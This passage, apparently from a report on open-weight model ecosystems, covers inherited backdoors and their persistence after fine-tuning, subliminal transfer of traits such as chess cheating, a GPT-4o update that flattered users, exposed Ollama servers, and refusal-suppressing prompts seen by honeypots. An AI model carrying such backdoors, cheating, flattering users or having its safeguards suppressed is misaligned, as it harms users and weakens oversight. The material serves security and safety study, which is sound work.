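*Inherited Weights* (2026) lists what a derivative takes from its base model, including most of its knowledge, its way of dividing text into tokens, its associations and cultural defaults, and hidden contents such as memorised training data. Derivatives also inherit weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight base models with five fine-tuned derivatives each, and found that attacks developed on a base model worked better against its derivatives than attacks developed on unrelated models.

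A derivative can also inherit a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but it doesn't reliably remove backdoors. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after the models were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found less persistence in a coding model. An ordinary backdoor worked 20% of the time after the adopter's fine-tuning, but one designed to last worked 74% of the time.

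Backdoors make it risky to estimate r from past failures. Without the trigger, every deployment behaves normally, so the records contain no shared failures. If the trigger then appears in material that many deployments read, those that still have the backdoor can all fail together.

Defenders can remove some backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adds a second, known backdoor to a compromised model and then trains the model to ignore it. In 115 experiments, adding the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the training removed almost all the rest. When a model contained several backdoors, adding the known one erased only about 36% of them. All the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, so the method may work less well on others.

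### Traits passed on through training data

Models in the same family can also acquire traits from each other, because people often fine-tune one model on text that another generated. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait even when the text is unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in Cloud and colleagues' tests, such preferences passed between models with the same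 base but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to shared starting weights. When a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it to imitate the teacher moves its weights in a direction similar to the teacher's own change, even if the training text is only numbers. A student that starts from different weights can learn the same numbers through changes that have little to do with cats.

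*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested what the teacher and student models need to have in common. It used small Pythia models, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. The second column below shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the third the median gain in those cases.

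| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. In another follow-up, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen and Llama students trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model.

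Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. One of their students chose wolves 50% of the time when it had the same standing instructions as in training. Without any instructions, it chose wolves 13% of the time, close to the 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of training an adapter. Tang and colleagues found it under full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model. Even if the effect were limited to adapters, it could still matter for Qwen, since most of Qwen's derivatives are adapters.

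More worrying traits than a preference for cats can spread this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. Another student, trained by a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute those probabilities.

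These are all laboratory demonstrations and don't show how often such transfer happens among published models. Still, an assessor who finds a harmful trait in one derivative should try to find out which other models in the family were trained on its output. The declared parents on a model hub aren't enough to establish this, because they identify the source of a model's weights but not of its training data.

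### Why no adopter counts the correlation

An operator choosing a model has reason to care about p, the chance that its own deployment will fail. In the first example, that chance is 1% whether r is 0 or 0.1. But adding the Nth deployment to a family raises the variance of the total number of failures by

p(1 − p)[1 + 2(N − 1)r]

For the thousandth deployment, this is about 2.0 if r = 0.1 and 0.0099 if r = 0, a 200-fold difference. The operator's own risk is the same in both cases. The extra risk falls on people who depend on many deployments at once, such as the repairers in the earlier example, so it is an externality. This extra risk grows with the size of the family.

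Suppose the operator could instead use an unrelated model that fails 1.2% of the time. This model would add only about 0.012 to the variance, but the operator's customers are better off with the shared one. If all 1,000 operators reason this way, they will all use the same model family, even though each has judged its own interests correctly.

The adopters can also lose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that rank the same job candidates, either independently or with a common algorithm. Each firm may prefer the common algorithm because it is more accurate. But if all the firms use it, they repeat each other's mistakes, and even if the algorithm never breaks down, the overall result can be worse than with less accurate but independent rankings.

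Monoculture can also benefit some applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Peng and Garg in which monoculture could help applicants find suitable matches but also made outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals. Kim and colleagues explain that about as many people get hired under monoculture, and those who receive offers have more choice of where to work.

### When one discovery serves everyone

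Sharing a base model can also lower p. When 1,000 operators share one base model instead of using ten unrelated ones, testers have one model to examine instead of ten, and any flaw they find is identified for every operator. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools an attacker would use. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

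Access to the base model can also help people inspect its derivatives. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a backdoor detector that works less well without the base model's weights. A company that adapts an open-weight model can supply those weights to an auditor, while a customer of a closed model usually can't.

But attackers can read about a flaw too. Suppose each deployment has a probability x of being attacked through the flaw before publication. After publication, the probability is zero for deployments that install a fix and y for the rest. Publication reduces the expected number of attacks if the share of deployments that install the fix is greater than

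1 − x/y

If publication makes an attack five times as likely, more than 80% of deployments have to install the fix for publication to reduce expected harm. If attackers already know about the flaw, publication doesn't make an attack more likely, so every installed fix helps. The case for publishing therefore depends on how likely attackers are to discover the flaw themselves and how many deployments install the fix.

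### How far fixes travel

Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

In the earlier example of the legal model, several parties must act before a fix reaches a deployment. After the developer publishes a corrected base model, the legal-software company must repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. Someone must then quantize the new version, and the operator must replace the old file on the server. If the company, the person who quantizes the model and the operator each do their part half the time, independently of each other, the fix reaches only 12.5% of such deployments. Even if each does so 90% of the time, it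 reaches only 73%, which is below the 80% needed above. Servers that nobody maintains don't get the fix at all.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. One was a popular model for classifying the sentiment of text, stored in a file format that can run hidden code when someone loads the model. Models can be converted to a safer format without retraining, but only 4 of this model's 24 derivatives used it. Several of the other 20 triggered security warnings and nobody had scanned most of them, though the old format alone doesn't make them dangerous.

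Nguyen and colleagues found 419 derivatives of all the flagged models, 43 of which the database had also flagged. They also found references to flagged models in 5,040 code repositories. These references don't prove that anyone uses the models in practice, and the most-referenced model exists only for software tests. In the code they analysed in detail, they found no checks of where a model came from, so a warning on the model's page could easily go unnoticed.

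These counts don't measure how quickly fixes spread. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a rough indication for Keras, a software library for building neural networks. In the three weeks after a March 2025 release with critical security fixes, two versions from 2023 still had about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Some of these downloads were probably automated, as some model downloads are. But updating a library is usually easier than repeating a fine-tune, so fixes may well reach derivative models more slowly.

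Operators can have good reasons to delay replacing a flawed model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that some systems store data produced by a model and have to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one has processed enough data. For example, a search company that has used a model to turn millions of documents into numbers can't immediately switch to a corrected model, because the new model's numbers mean something different.

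Limited evidence suggests that a shared discovery mainly benefits people with the time and skill to act on it. The developer can make it easier to act on by publishing a fix that doesn't require new weights. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* proposes separating a model's task from the job of securing its input. An operator could then block a known attack with a filter, without changing the model or its stored data. Since derivatives tend to share their base model's weaknesses, the same filter might protect many of them. It would not help applicants whom a hiring model wrongly rejects at every company, because their applications contain nothing to block.

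## Telling abandoned deployments from overused ones

Before choosing a remedy, an assessor has to find out whether a deployment does harm because people use it too much or because nobody looks after it. An overused deployment is one whose use harms others, with nobody limiting that harm or charging for it. An abandoned deployment still responds to requests, but nobody patches it, monitors it or takes responsibility for it. Publishing a fix doesn't help an abandoned deployment, and neither does limiting how much its owner may use it.

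Overuse does more harm with each use, so limiting use or making users pay for the harm reduces it. An abandoned deployment does more harm the longer it goes without upkeep, and that harm falls only when someone takes charge of the copy or shuts it down.

### How the two costs grow

Suppose a busy translation service answers 10,000 requests a day, and the pollution from each one costs other people 0.1 euro cents. The total is 10 euros a day, and halving the number of requests would cut it to 5 euros.

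Now suppose a shop owner sets up a server to try out a chatbot and then forgets about it. If there is a 0.2% chance each day that someone takes the server over, the chance that this happens within a year is

1 − 0.998^365 ≈ 52%

even if the owner never uses it. A limit on the owner's requests would leave this figure unchanged.

The 0.2% is invented, and the real chance probably rises over time as attackers learn about unpatched flaws. If it rose steadily from 0.2% to 0.4% over the year, the total would be about 67%.

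Shutting the server down after three months instead of a year shortens its life by 75% but avoids 93% of the days it would spend, on average, under someone else's control. At a constant 0.2% daily chance of takeover, and assuming nobody takes the server back, that average is about 106 days in the first year but only about 8 in the first 90 days.

| | Heavily used | Little used |
|---|---|---|
| **Attended** | Possibly overused: limit use or charge for the harm | Usually no action needed |
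| **Unattended** | Abandoned, and possibly overused as well: block access, then find an owner or shut it down | Abandoned: find an owner or shut it down |

Heavy use isn't the same as overuse. If the operator of a busy server already pays for the harm it causes, for example through a carbon tax, there is no reason to limit the server's use further.

### Abandoned projects and abandoned servers

The idea that abandonment is the typical tragedy of a digital commons comes from research on open-source software. A software project suffers when its developers stop working on it before it is finished or as good as it could be, rather than from overuse, as a pasture or fishery does. Schweik and English set out this reasoning in *Identifying Success and Abandonment of Free/Libre and Open Source (FLOSS) Commons* (2007). In *Internet Success* (2012), they analysed more than 170,000 projects to find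 out why people keep working on some and give up on many others early.

Researchers counted abandoned projects using records from SourceForge, then the leading site for hosting open-source software. They mainly treated a project as abandoned if it had gone a year without a new release. By this rule and a few smaller ones, 63% of 107,747 projects were abandoned in 2006. *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action* (Schweik and English, 2013) gives figures for 2009 that add up to 69% of 174,333 projects.

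They also checked 300 of the 2006 classifications by hand. Among projects classed as abandoned before their first release, 11.5% were still active, as were 7.9% of those classed as abandoned later. So the rule was fairly accurate for software projects, but it would not work for models, because a software project normally needs new releases, while a model file is often finished on the day its developer uploads it. The rule also counted a project as a success if it had three useful releases spread over at least six months, even if its developers had since stopped work. The successes could therefore include programs that many people still run but nobody maintains, which is the case that matters most for security.

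The harm is different too, because an abandoned server keeps running, whereas the main loss from an abandoned software project is the software that never gets written.

Raza and colleagues draw on the same research tradition but write that, unlike in traditional open-source software, the key risk in open-source AI is "not abandonment but uncontrolled aggregate resource use". They give electricity and water figures for resource use but no data on abandonment. Testing the comparison would require knowing how many deployments nobody looks after and how much harm they do. The closest evidence comes from scans of the internet.

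### What the scans counted

Most of these scans look for Ollama, a program that lets people install a model with one command. The scanner sends a short request to many internet addresses and records which ones reply. Anyone can get a list of the models on an open Ollama server without a password.

Published totals differ greatly. Tailscale, which sells private networking, describes an early scan by Cisco's Talos security team. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a much longer scan, which the security group ran with the scanning company Censys. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN, and *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Rapid7.

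| Who scanned | Period | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | A single search, mostly within 10 minutes | Exposed Ollama servers | Just over 1,100 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Mysterium VPN | Reported September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Rapid7 | November 10, 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

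The largest figure is a running total, so it doesn't show how many servers were open at one time. SentinelLABS and Censys made 7.23 million observations in 293 days, so they saw at most about 25,000 hosts a day on average. Some machines may also be counted more than once, because a machine's internet address can change on the kind of network that serves homes. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on such networks.

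The length of a scan also affects which servers it finds. Suppose 100 servers appear each day and vanish the next, while one other server appears each day and stays for 300 days. A scan on any single day finds 100 short-lived servers and 300 long-lived ones, so 75% are long-lived. A running total over 300 days contains about 30,000 short-lived servers and 600 long-lived ones, so only 2% are long-lived. SentinelLABS's data are similarly skewed. The group saw 36% of hosts exactly once, while the 13% it saw more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of observations. An assessor should use a one-day count to measure how much is open to attack today.

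Mysterium VPN counted endpoints, which are addresses where a program accepts requests. One machine can have several, so its total isn't comparable with the others. Only 2% of the endpoints had an HTTP authentication gate, a login the server requires before it responds. Some of the rest may have had another kind of protection, such as a login page inside the application.

About 80% of the open servers that Cisco Talos found had no model available. That leaves roughly 220 that could answer a question, though outsiders could still have uploaded models to the others. Intruder, another security company, tested open Ollama servers directly by sending them the word "Hello", while Rapid7 sent no prompts. A reply is better evidence of a working model than a list of models, but getting one requires using a stranger's computer without permission.

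*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found 63% more AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet than nine months earlier. This could have happened without any rise in neglect if companies were running 63% more of it.

### When is an exposed server abandoned?

None of these scans counted abandoned deployments. An owner can use a server every day without realising it is open to everyone. A newly installed Ollama server accepts connections only from its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Cornelißen points out that the installation example for Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, makes the port reachable from outside by default, and that ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't block it. Someone who follows the instructions and switches on ufw may reasonably believe the server is private.

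Other open servers are decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 that the fraud-detection company Vectoral set up to look like carelessly configured AI servers. A scanner would probably count them as exposed, but Vectoral was monitoring every request.

High uptime doesn't show that a host has been abandoned. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that were running models and were online 87% of the time on average. Some may be forgotten machines that somebody still pays for, but many are probably in daily use. SentinelLABS describes hosts that stay reachable as useful to their operators.

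To show that a deployment is abandoned, an assessor needs evidence about each part of the definition. The assessor can test for patching by checking the software's version several times over a few months. Ollama fixed a serious flaw in version 0.1.34 and another in version 0.17.1, so a server that still runs a version older than 0.17.1 long after that release has missed at least one important fix. But a hospital may keep an old version on purpose because it has tested that version thoroughly and runs it behind other protection.

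For watching, the best evidence is something odd that an attentive owner would have removed. Rapid7 looked for this in the servers' model lists. When an outsider loads a model onto an open server or creates one there, its name appears in the list. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%:

- 3,091 servers had marker entries with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own internet address.
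- 1,817 had models loaded from a bare numerical address, and 1,721 had models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites. Loading a model from such an address tells whoever runs it that the server obeys commands and can make outgoing connections.
- 1,190 listed "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" together, which are names of closed models and were probably small open models under false names.
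- 55 had entries containing disguised paths to files such as the system's password file.

A server can appear in several of these groups. The false names are the weakest evidence, because an owner might rename a model so that a program written for a closed model will accept it. The markers are harder to explain away, and they alone cover 40% of the servers.

Even so, a marker shows only that somebody got in once, not that the owner has abandoned the server. Some markers are stronger evidence because outsiders created them in June and they were still there in November. Anyone who looked at the model list in those five months could have noticed them. Cornelißen doesn't say how many servers had such old markers, and that number would be a better estimate of neglect than the 54.8%.

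The 54.8% also can't be converted into a daily risk without knowing how long the servers had been open. If all of them had been open for 13 months, the figure would imply a 0.2% chance of a visit per day, the same as the invented chance of takeover above. If they had been open for one month, it would imply 2.6%. Most of these visits also fall short of a takeover. For instance, the file paths show what the intruders wanted, but Rapid7 could not establish that they got it.

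Finding out whether anyone is responsible for the server is the slowest part, because the assessor has to contact the owner and wait. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16–19% of the hosts it studied, depending on the method. Outsiders probably can't identify the owners of a much larger share, since knowing that an address belongs to a phone company doesn't reveal which customer has it. The assessor may have to ask the network's operator to pass on a message. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL: Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021) is one of a series of reports for this purpose. It gives subscribing network operators a list of possibly vulnerable machines on their networks, so a warning can reach the operator even if the server's owner never reads it.

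If the software is out of date, strangers' entries have been in the list for months and nobody replies to repeated messages, the deployment has most likely been abandoned. An assessor who applies this rule to thousands of servers should check a random sample by hand, as Schweik and English did. The check will be harder than theirs was, because a server has no public project page showing its owner's activity.

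### Neglected by the owner, used by strangers

A server can be abandoned and overused at once. In the earlier example, a stranger put a quantized legal model on a rented server and connected it to a website. Suppose this person loses interest and stops using it, but the rent is still charged to their credit card. Anyone who judges the server by its owner's use would classify it as "little used", even if other people send it thousands of requests a day.

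According to SentinelLABS, the owner in such a case pays for electricity and equipment, while the intruder gets the output at no extra cost. In terms of the earlier example of the thousand deployers, the intruder's private cost c is close to zero, so any request with even a tiny benefit b is worth sending. If b = 1 and the cost to the owner and everyone else is 3, society loses 2 per request. A price would deter the intruder, but someone has to be managing the server to set one.

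The owner's bill can be large if the server is connected to a paid service. The security company Sysdig calls running AI models at a victim's expense with stolen login details "LLMjacking", and estimated in 2024 that it could cost a victim $46,000 a day in the worst case. With an open Ollama server, a stranger may not need to steal login details. Rapid7 found that 79% of the servers it examined listed at least one model that runs on Ollama's own cloud rather than on the server. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account, outsiders could use that account through the open server. Rapid7 could not tell how many owners had signed in.

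It is less clear how much strangers use such servers. Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and over four weeks 11,312 addresses sent them 426,832 requests. But about three-quarters of the requests were only checks of which models were available or whether the server was working, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

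Those requests for text, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards, come to about 80 per decoy per day. At the earlier upper figure of 0.10 watt-hours per short answer, 80 answers use about 8 watt-hours, whereas an idle H100 with a program loaded uses about 2,900 watt-hours a day. If real servers get similar traffic, strangers add almost nothing to the electricity that a forgotten machine already wastes. Real servers may get more traffic, because visitors who detect a decoy presumably go elsewhere. Many visitors sent riddles about sheep, with different numbers each time, apparently to test whether a real model was answering.

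A few requests can do a lot of harm to the victims of an attack, even if they use only a few cents of electricity. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026, three separate operators connected hacking tools to the company's decoy servers and used them as the tools' AI model. Two of the tools were designed to break into computer systems largely on their own. The third was a coding agent that was helping to reverse-engineer websites, with instructions meant to suppress refusals.

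Intruders can also do more than ask questions. About 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's scan advertised that their models could call tools, such as programs that run code or fetch data. Some visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried to replace the model with one of their own, which would let them control the answers other users get. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks in which intruders steal login details, secure lasting access and mine cryptocurrency on exposed AI systems. A limit on requests to the model wouldn't stop someone who uses the machine's processors directly.

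Abandoned copies also share parts, so they can fail together, as the previous section described. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure it tried, and that 48% of hosts used the same quantization format. If someone finds a flaw in that format, attentive owners can install a fix, but abandoned servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

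The evidence therefore supports Raza and colleagues' ranking for electricity and water, where total use matters, including use by forgotten machines. It doesn't support the ranking for harm in general, because a neglected server that uses hardly any electricity can help someone break into a hospital's network, and no footprint calculation would show this. To compare the two risks overall, we would need to know how many deployments are abandoned, how often intruders take them over and how much damage they do on average. The scans provide only a rough upper limit on the number of abandoned deployments.

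### Old names and old files on a hub

Developers can also abandon a model's page on a hub. The file can't carry out an attack on its own, but software may keep downloading it long after the developer has left.

Programs usually fetch a model by its address on the hub, which consists of an account name and a model name. Suppose a small company publishes a translation model and closes its account two years later, while 300 programs still contain the address. At first these programs get an error message or keep using a saved copy. But if the hub lets someone else register the old account name, the new holder can upload a different model under the same address. Any of the 300 programs that fetches the model again will then run the new one, even though the program's code hasn't changed.

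Like the risk from an abandoned server, the risk from an abandoned name grows with time, because each day gives someone another chance to register the name. The risk also depends on how many programs still use the address. A download count from before the account closed gives a rough estimate of that number, as does a search of public code for the address.

A recent attack shows the danger of content changing behind a name, although in this case the account had not changed hands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models from an account called Mir2k that carried hidden software for controlling Windows computers remotely. Downloads before November 26 included the software but nothing to start it. That day the uploader changed the model's chat template, a small script that prepares each prompt, so that the model began every reply with a command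 to unpack and run the software. Anyone who had tested an earlier download and then fetched the model again under the same name would have received the more dangerous version. By the next day the two models together had 1,946 downloads, though a download doesn't prove that a computer was infected.

The user of a model can prevent silent replacement, including by a malicious update, by fetching one exact version, identified by a code computed from its contents, or by keeping a private copy. If the original disappears, the program then stops with an error instead of accepting a substitute. But it also does not receive corrections, so someone has to review the chosen version from time to time to keep the model from becoming permanently outdated.

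The hub can solve the problem of reused names more thoroughly by never giving a closed account's name to anyone else. This inconveniences a few people who want the name, but it protects users who unknowingly depend on the old account's name. A hub that wants to recycle names could at least exclude those whose models had many downloads, or keep the old models' addresses blocked when someone else takes over the name.

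An old model that people still download isn't necessarily a problem. For example, automated tests download short-lived copies of OPT-125M that don't need updating. Meta would break these tests if it deleted the model for being obsolete, so it would do better to keep the page and control of its name, and add a notice that points other users to a newer model.

### Checks and remedies

An assessor who suspects that a deployment is abandoned or overused can work through the following checks. Access comes first because an open server can do damage before anyone finds its owner.

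1. **Can outsiders use it without logging in?** The owner, or someone with the owner's permission, should ask for the model list from a different network, such as a mobile phone's. Any list means that the server is open, even an empty one. If no reply comes, the owner should still check other ports, domains and newer-style internet addresses (IPv6). When the server is open, the remedy is to restrict it to the local machine or a private network, or to put a proper login in front of it.
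2. **Have strangers left anything behind?** The owner compares the model list with what the team installed. If an entry has no innocent explanation, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting it and saving the logs before deleting anything, then changing every password and key it could reach, and rebuilding it from scratch. Deleting the unfamiliar model isn't enough, and a clean list doesn't prove that nobody got in, since intruders can delete their entries.
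3. **Does anyone answer for it?** An outside assessor can write to the owner, the hosting company and the network operator, and set a date for a reply. If someone takes responsibility, the remedy is to update the software and name a person to maintain it. If nobody does, the hosting company should cut off access and later shut the server down. SentinelLABS notes that for machines in private homes there is often no company with the power to do this. An internet provider can still notify the customer, and under some contracts it may be able to block the port.
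4. **Who uses it, and how much?** Once access is under control and someone is in charge, the owner can read the logs. If the users are legitimate but impose costs on others, the remedies for overuse apply, such as a limit on requests, a charge that reflects the harm, or unloading the model when it is idle. If hardly anyone uses the server, shutting it down is usually simpler than maintaining it.
5. **Does other software depend on it?** Before shutting down a server or deleting a model, the owner should look for programs that still call it. If there are any, their operators need a warning and a replacement first.

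The second check can also create legal duties. Rapid7 found models for turning text into searchable numbers on 28% of the open servers, and suspects that many of them are connected to internal documents. If intruders may have reached personal data in the European Union, the organisation responsible generally has 72 hours after learning of a notifiable breach to report it.

An assessor outside the organisation can't do most of this, and shouldn't try to log in to a stranger's server or switch it off. They can still record the server's version and model list over time, as far as the law allows, and pass the evidence to someone with authority over the machine.

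### Setting an end date

A responsible person is easier to find on the day a server starts than two years later. The operator can record a name, a contact address and an end date at launch, and the hosting company can shut the server down on that date unless someone renews it. If renewal is required every 90 days and the daily risk is the same 0.2%, a server whose owner disappears right after launch would spend about 8 days on average under an intruder's control before it closed, compared with 106 days if it ran for the whole year.

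Automatic shutdown can also affect people who have merely missed an email. Suppose a hosting company asks 1,000 customers to renew and 70 don't reply, of whom 50 have abandoned their servers and 20 still use them. If the company deletes all 70 customers' servers, it destroys 20 working services. If it first blocks outside access for two weeks and keeps the data, most of the 20 will notice because their own users complain, and the company can restore their service within minutes. The company is unlikely to hear from strangers who were using the 50 abandoned servers.

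After shutting down the program, the owner should also cancel the server's keys to other services, delete any documents stored for the model to search, and remove the server's internet address from programs and domain records that refer to it. If those references remain, whoever rents the address next may receive requests meant for the old server, including any private information they contain.

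## What ecosystem-level monitoring can achieve

Someone has to notice a deployment before it can be repaired or shut down. No single organisation can observe a whole model family, because the developer has the training records, the hub has the download counts, and whoever runs a server has its logs. Ecosystem-level monitoring combines these records to follow a model family and its deployments over time.

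Monitoring methods are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It covered only individual AI systems, not the wider ecosystem, but even there practitioners complained that they had no trusted standards for what to measure or how. Much of the evidence consists of anonymous remarks from workshop participants, so it shows what people find difficult but not how common each difficulty is. NIST published the report in March and invited comments on how best to support people who do this work (NIST, 2026).

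### Who can see what

Suppose the legal model from the earlier examples sometimes invents court rulings. Six groups might come across the problem, each in a different way.

| Who | Signal | Coverage | Typical delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complaints, forum posts, abuse of their own hosted service | People who get in touch, and their own customers | Short for their own service, otherwise weeks or more | Copies that other people run |
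| Model hubs | Uploads, declared parents, downloads, abuse reports | Everything on their own site | Short for uploads; for abuse, until someone complains | Anything that happens after a download |
| Companies that host models for others | Requests, answers, customer accounts | Their own customers | Almost none | Copies running elsewhere |
| Internet scanners | Servers that reply, software versions, model names | Public addresses and ports that they check | Until the next scan | Private networks, and what people use a server for |
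| Incident databases | Descriptions of harm | Mostly cases that reach the news | Weeks to months | Harm that nobody notices or can trace to a model |
| Public evaluators | Test results | Models they choose to test | Days to never | Real use, and versions uploaded after the test |

Developers of open-weight models depend mostly on other people to tell them about problems. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends that developers watch forums and social media and give users a clear way to report them. But a lawyer who complains about a court ruling invented by a website will probably name the website, and the developer may not realise that the site uses its base model.

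Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable closed services. If scammers try a new kind of fraud on a closed service, others are probably trying it with downloaded models too. Tse and colleagues concede that such signals "do not close the visibility gap". The signals are weakest for people who choose an open-weight model because a closed service would ban them, since their activity may never appear in a closed service's logs.

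A hub can monitor many models, but it can't see what happens to them after they are downloaded. Outsiders see even less. Longpre and colleagues note that their public dashboard uses less precise download data than the internal records behind their study. Training data is also disclosed less often for the models people download. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, which makes it harder to find models that picked up a trait from another model's output.

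Companies that host models can see the most, because requests and answers pass through their machines. They can monitor a customer's use much as the provider of a closed model can. Partnership on AI points out that nobody knows how many people prefer hosted models to running their own, so the share of total use these companies can observe is also unknown. That share is probably highest for very large models, which few people have the hardware to run, and lowest for small ones that work on a laptop.

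Scanners can cover many kinds of software at once. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports 320,102 public services across 15 frameworks. Rapid7 counted 7,675 open Ollama servers in November 2026, but the two scans covered different software, so the difference between their counts does not show whether exposure rose or fell.

Public evaluators could test the legal model on questions about real rulings, but someone has to select it for testing first. Casper and colleagues report that hubs host so many models that even the hubs struggle to identify those that break their rules. If 1.5% of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face account for nearly all downloads, evaluators would have to test about 44,000 models to cover them. This would help most ordinary users but miss a scam-writing model with 150 downloads. Participants in the NIST workshops added that outside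 evaluations are often done only once, so a result from March may not apply to a version uploaded in June. Casper and colleagues also report that some major open-weight developers impede good-faith safety tests with legal or technical obstacles.

An assessor should first decide which harm matters and then look for the group most likely to see it, even if that group's data are harder to get. With so many gaps, assessors may be tempted to monitor whatever is easiest to count, such as downloads, which workshop participants called the streetlight effect.

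### What incident databases leave out

An incident database collects descriptions of harm involving AI systems. Examples include the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. For the legal model, an entry might describe a judge fining a lawyer for citing an invented ruling.

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why the entries are hard to use. Each database has its own criteria, so an assessor can't compare their totals directly. Coverage depends heavily on news reports, and companies have little incentive to report their own failures. No central body takes reports, and workshop participants were unsure where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

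Databases also tend to miss harm that is spread thinly across many people. If a model's bad advice costs 100,000 people one euro each, the total loss is the same as in a 100,000-euro fraud, but probably nobody will report it.

Incident databases are especially likely to undercount harms from open-weight models. Someone harmed by a closed service usually knows which company runs it, whereas the victim of a scam message from an unknown server can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Suppose open-weight and closed models each cause 100 incidents, and reporters can identify the model in 10 of the open-weight incidents and 60 of the closed ones. The database would show six times as many incidents for closed models, so a low count is poor evidence that a model family is safe.

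An entry can still help if it names the exact version of the model, how it was quantized and the program that served it, because someone can then look up the model's lineage and test related models for the same fault. One such entry may reveal a flaw that thousands of derivatives share. Partnership on AI recommends that developers, hubs and application makers offer secure reporting channels, consider protection for whistleblowers and pass anonymised data to shared databases. It adds that the channels help only if people know about them and are willing to use them.

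### Estimating what two scans missed

No internet scan finds every exposed server, but two independent scans can give a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose one scan finds 4,000 servers, another finds 3,000, and 1,200 are on both lists. The first scan found 40% of the servers on the second list. If it also found about 40% of all exposed servers, there are about 10,000 in total. The two scans found 5,800 between them, so they both missed about 4,200.

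1. The second scan found 1,200 of the first scan's 4,000 servers, which is 30%.
2. If it found 30% of all servers, its own 3,000 must be 30% of the total.
3. The total is therefore 3,000 ÷ 0.3 = 10,000.

In general, if the scans find n₁ and n₂ servers with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists contain 4,000 + 3,000 − 1,200 = 5,800 different servers, so both scans missed about 4,200 of the estimated 10,000. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

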